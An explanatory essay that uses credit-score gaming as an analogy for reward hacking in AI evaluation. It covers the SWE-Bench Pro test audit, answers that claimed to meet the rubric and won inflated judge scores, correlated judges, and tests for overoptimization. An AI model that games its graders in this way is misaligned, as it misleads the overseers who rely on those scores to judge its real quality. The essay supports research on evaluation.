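Credit files contain real errors, so a bureau that closed its dispute channel to stop credit washing would also leave people unable to remove false debts. Graders make errors too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks that an AI system passes if its code passes hidden tests. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of those broken, and a separate review by software engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken. Some tests rejected working code for lacking details the instructions never mentioned, and others accepted incomplete code.

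Borrowers have little reason to report an error that raises their score, so disputes mostly push scores up. OpenAI's reviewers looked for errors that raised scores as well as errors that lowered them, and the results suggest that both checks were needed. Leading models had reached a pass rate of 80.3 percent, so if 30 percent of the tasks were broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if they passed every sound task.

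A developer can also discard a doubtful task, an option a bureau doesn't have when Dana files a dispute. Credit disputes let the scored party argue its own case, and a developer shouldn't copy that. In *OPD Before RL*, one answer to a physics problem described the derivation it was supposed to contain and included claims that it was "at least 7000 words long" and met the rubric. The judge gave it full marks, but gave 0.648 out of 1 to another policy's answer that had the equations written out. An appeal against a grade should rest on evidence that the policy didn't write, such as the result of running its code.

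### Use several graders and cutoffs

Mortgage lenders looked less closely at borrowers whose credit scores passed 620. A developer that releases any model above a fixed safety score, without further checks, could make the same mistake. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2018) separates the problem of bringing a measure closer to the real goal from the problem of stopping people from exploiting the gap that remains. A second evaluator can help with both, but it helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

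Suppose two judges each accept 20 percent of bad answers, and an answer must pass both. If their mistakes are independent, only 4 percent of bad answers get through. If their mistakes are identical, 20 percent still do. Two judges built from the same language model may make nearly identical mistakes. Requiring both to accept an answer can also reject more good ones. If each judge independently rejects 10 percent of good answers, the pair rejects 19 percent.

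Borrowers rarely get enough tries to find the 4 percent, but a policy in training does. Keeping one grader out of training helps. Even then, a developer who compares ten versions of a policy and releases the one this grader scores highest is using the grader for best-of-10 selection, and each round of selection makes the grader a little less independent.

### Retire graders with care

Fair Isaac announced a filter for rented accounts in 2008, but it still hasn't reached many mortgages because so many fees and contracts depend on Classic FICO. AI developers can switch much faster. OpenAI stopped relying on SWE-bench Verified, an earlier set of programming tasks, after finding design flaws and contamination, which usually means that models have seen test material in training. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that recommendation after the audit.

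A newer grader isn't necessarily better. Classic FICO is older than VantageScore 4.0 but predicts mortgage defaults about as well. Switching graders also makes it harder to compare new models with old ones. A developer can reduce both problems by running the old and new graders on the same answers for a while and having people review the answers that the two graders score differently.

### Keep checking against outcomes

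Lenders eventually find out which borrowers defaulted. For AI answers, the nearest equivalent is often a fresh set of human ratings, and one round at the start isn't enough. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) distinguishes a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of stories from its accuracy on stories from a changing policy. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) tracks the false-pass rate, or how often a judge passes work that failed. A rising rate is a direct sign that the judge has begun to reward appearance.

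Human ratings can also help predict how much optimization is worth doing. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, estimate the gain in human-rated quality as

*A* × √KL + *B* × KL,

where *A* measures how closely the proxy's scores follow human ratings, and *B* corrects for how good the highest-scoring answers really are. A developer can estimate both from a few hundred answers that several people have rated. If *A* is 0.5 and *B* is −0.6, the predicted gain at a KL of 0.10 is about 0.10 rating points. Using *A* alone would predict 0.16. Two reward models that correlate equally well with human ratings can therefore produce different gains.

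The method beat simpler forecasts on several sets of human ratings, but Choi and colleagues tested it only under very light optimization, up to a KL of 0.10. Keeping the better of two answers gives a KL of about 0.19. In one experiment that trained a policy, the real gain was about half of what ideal reweighting would have produced, so developers still need to collect new ratings during training.

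### The equal-score test

Researchers found that young authorized users defaulted more often than other young borrowers with the same credit score. Developers can make the same comparison between a policy trained against a reward model and the policy it started from. They can take answers from both policies that the reward model scored equally and ask independent judges to rate them without knowing which policy wrote each one. If the judges rate the trained policy's answers lower, its reward model scores are inflated.

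Suppose a developer gives both policies the same 350 prompts and keeps one answer from each policy per prompt, all scoring close to 0.80. Judges accept 245 of the starting policy's answers (70 percent) and 210 of the trained policy's (60 percent). The gap is 10 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval about 3 to 17). If judges also accept 60 percent of the starting policy's answers that score 0.70, then training has inflated the score that corresponds to 60 percent acceptance from 0.70 to 0.80.

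To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap between acceptance rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5 percent significance level, the developer needs about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

answers from each policy.

| Starting policy's answers accepted | Trained policy's answers accepted | Answers needed from each policy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 90 |
| 70% | 60% | 350 |
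| 70% | 65% | 1,370 |
| 70% | 68% | 8,400 |

Pairing answers by prompt usually reduces these numbers somewhat. Asking several judges about each answer helps less than one might expect, because their verdicts are correlated. With three judges per answer and a correlation of 0.5, 700 verdicts on about 233 answers provide only as much information as 350 independent ones. *WorldReward* (2026), which presents a reward model for AI-generated video, accounts for this by calculating uncertainty from pairs of videos rather than individual verdicts.

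Two existing studies come close to this test. *OPD Before RL* compared two policies that had trained against the same judge and received average scores of 0.830 and 0.894. The researchers searched the policies' answers for claims that the answer was correct or met the rubric, and flagged 75.2 percent of the first policy's answers and 1.7 percent of the second's. They then told the judge to regrade the flagged answers and give no credit for such claims. The averages fell to 0.404 and 0.889, so the original scores were similar even though the first depended far more on these claims. This search could find only a trick that the researchers already knew about, whereas independent judges might notice a new one.

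METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared 296 code changes written by AI with 47 written by people, all of which had passed the same kind of automated test. Four open-source software maintainers reviewed the changes without being told which were which. They would have accepted 68 percent of the human changes but only about a third to a half of the AI changes.

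METR warns against treating this as a fair comparison between people and AI. The people could usually revise their work after feedback, while the AI models had one attempt. The project had also already accepted every human change once. With only 47 human changes, their true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 55 to 81 percent. A developer could avoid the first two problems by comparing two versions of the same policy.

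### How the test can mislead

Equal ratings don't rule out gaming. In the earlier example, a proxy score equals true quality plus random error of the same variance. If training raises a policy's average true quality from 0 to 2, then answers with a proxy score of 4 have an average true quality of 2 before training and 3 after, because a weaker policy's high scores depend more on luck. Without gaming, judges should therefore prefer the trained policy's answers. If they rate the two equally, gaming may have cancelled out the difference. A fairer comparison would use a policy that reached the same average quality in another way, such as by training on good examples.

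The starting policy's answers may also never score as high as the trained policy's best, which would leave developers with no unoptimized answers for comparison in the range where overoptimization is likely to be worst. They could sample more answers from the starting policy until some score that high, but picking out those answers is best-of-*n* selection, which is itself a form of optimization.

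Judges can make mistakes that hide a reward model's flaws. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites evidence that training on human preferences can make models more persuasive, so that people accept wrong answers more often. If the judges and the reward model both favor confident answers, the test won't detect that bias. Using tasks with known answers, and revealing those answers only after the judges give a first verdict, would show how often wrong answers persuade them.

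Ties can also make human and model judges seem to disagree more than they do. In a small blind comparison in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the majority of human judges preferred a trained policy on 50.7 percent of prompts and the original policy on 8.7 percent. For model judges, the figures were 63.3 and 13.3 percent. The main difference was that people called more ties. With ties excluded, the trained policy won 85 percent of the human comparisons and 83 percent of the model ones.

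### Strong scores or weak attacks?

After two decades of public advice, paid brokers and software for raising scores, classic FICO still ranks mortgage borrowers well. An optimistic reading is that a proxy can survive gaming without being perfect. *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction* (Gamba and Hennesy, 2024) shows one way this can happen. In some cases, a lender can reward a number so strongly that every borrower inflates it by the same amount, and the lender can then predict as well as if nobody had inflated it.

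A single policy might game a reward model more uniformly than millions of borrowers game a credit score. If the policy adds the same flattering sentence to every answer, the reward model may still rank those answers correctly, though it will overrate them compared with another policy's answers.

Optimists can also point out that gaming produces information. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) describes a decision-maker who watches people change their features and learns from the results which features affect the outcome. A developer can do this deliberately by training a policy against a reward model, studying what goes wrong and fixing it before release. Some reward models also seem to hold up under optimization. In a study of the video model it had helped to train, *WorldReward* agreed with people on 70.3 percent of judgments about whether videos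 followed the intended actions and 72.9 percent of judgments about visual quality. GPT-5.5 did about as well, but without a figure from before training, we can't tell whether *WorldReward*'s agreement with people had fallen.

On a pessimistic reading, credit scores lasted because most borrowers can't or don't search hard for ways to game them. With the same scorecard, a lender would barely notice if 5 percent of the people with a score of 910 had used Marcus's trick, but if all of them had, defaults would almost double, from 90 to 170 per 1,000 loans.

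The contrast is greater when flaws are rare. Suppose one answer in 10,000 triggers a bug that gives it a perfect score. A borrower who tried one random change a month for ten years would have about a 1 percent chance of finding an equally rare flaw in a credit score. A developer who samples 10,000 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one has a 63 percent chance of picking an answer that triggers the bug. Ten thousand borrowers on a forum would have the same chance in a month, but other people would still have to copy the trick one by one, while training can quickly spread it across the policy's answers.

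*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that developers need to limit optimization on principle because nobody can predict where a proxy will break down. This is too strong when a proxy declines gradually, since Gao and colleagues' curve stayed accurate well beyond the samples they used to choose it. But it is a fair warning about rare flaws, since 300 rated answers would have only a 3 percent chance of including the one-in-10,000 bug.

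Wang and Huang add that evaluation gets harder as AI agents gain tools, because tools can also go wrong in combination. Ten tools form 45 possible pairs, so a developer has 55 things to check, counting both tools and pairs. With 20 tools, the total is 210. A developer who adds one check per tool would see coverage fall from 18 percent to under 10 percent. This probably understates coverage, since one check of the finished work can catch errors from many combinations.

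The credit evidence fits the pessimistic reading better. Scores misled lenders most when someone searched or selected systematically, as mortgage lenders did before 2007 and as people who invent borrowers still do. But unlike a lender, who can't control how many tricks people try, a developer can limit the search by choosing how many answers to sample and when to stop training.

Both readings are testable. Lenders could compare people who reached a score of 700 with the help of a loan officer's software with people who had 700 without it. If the first group defaulted more, that would suggest weak search had kept the score predictive. Developers could run the equal-score test every hundred training steps and see whether the gap stays near zero or grows.
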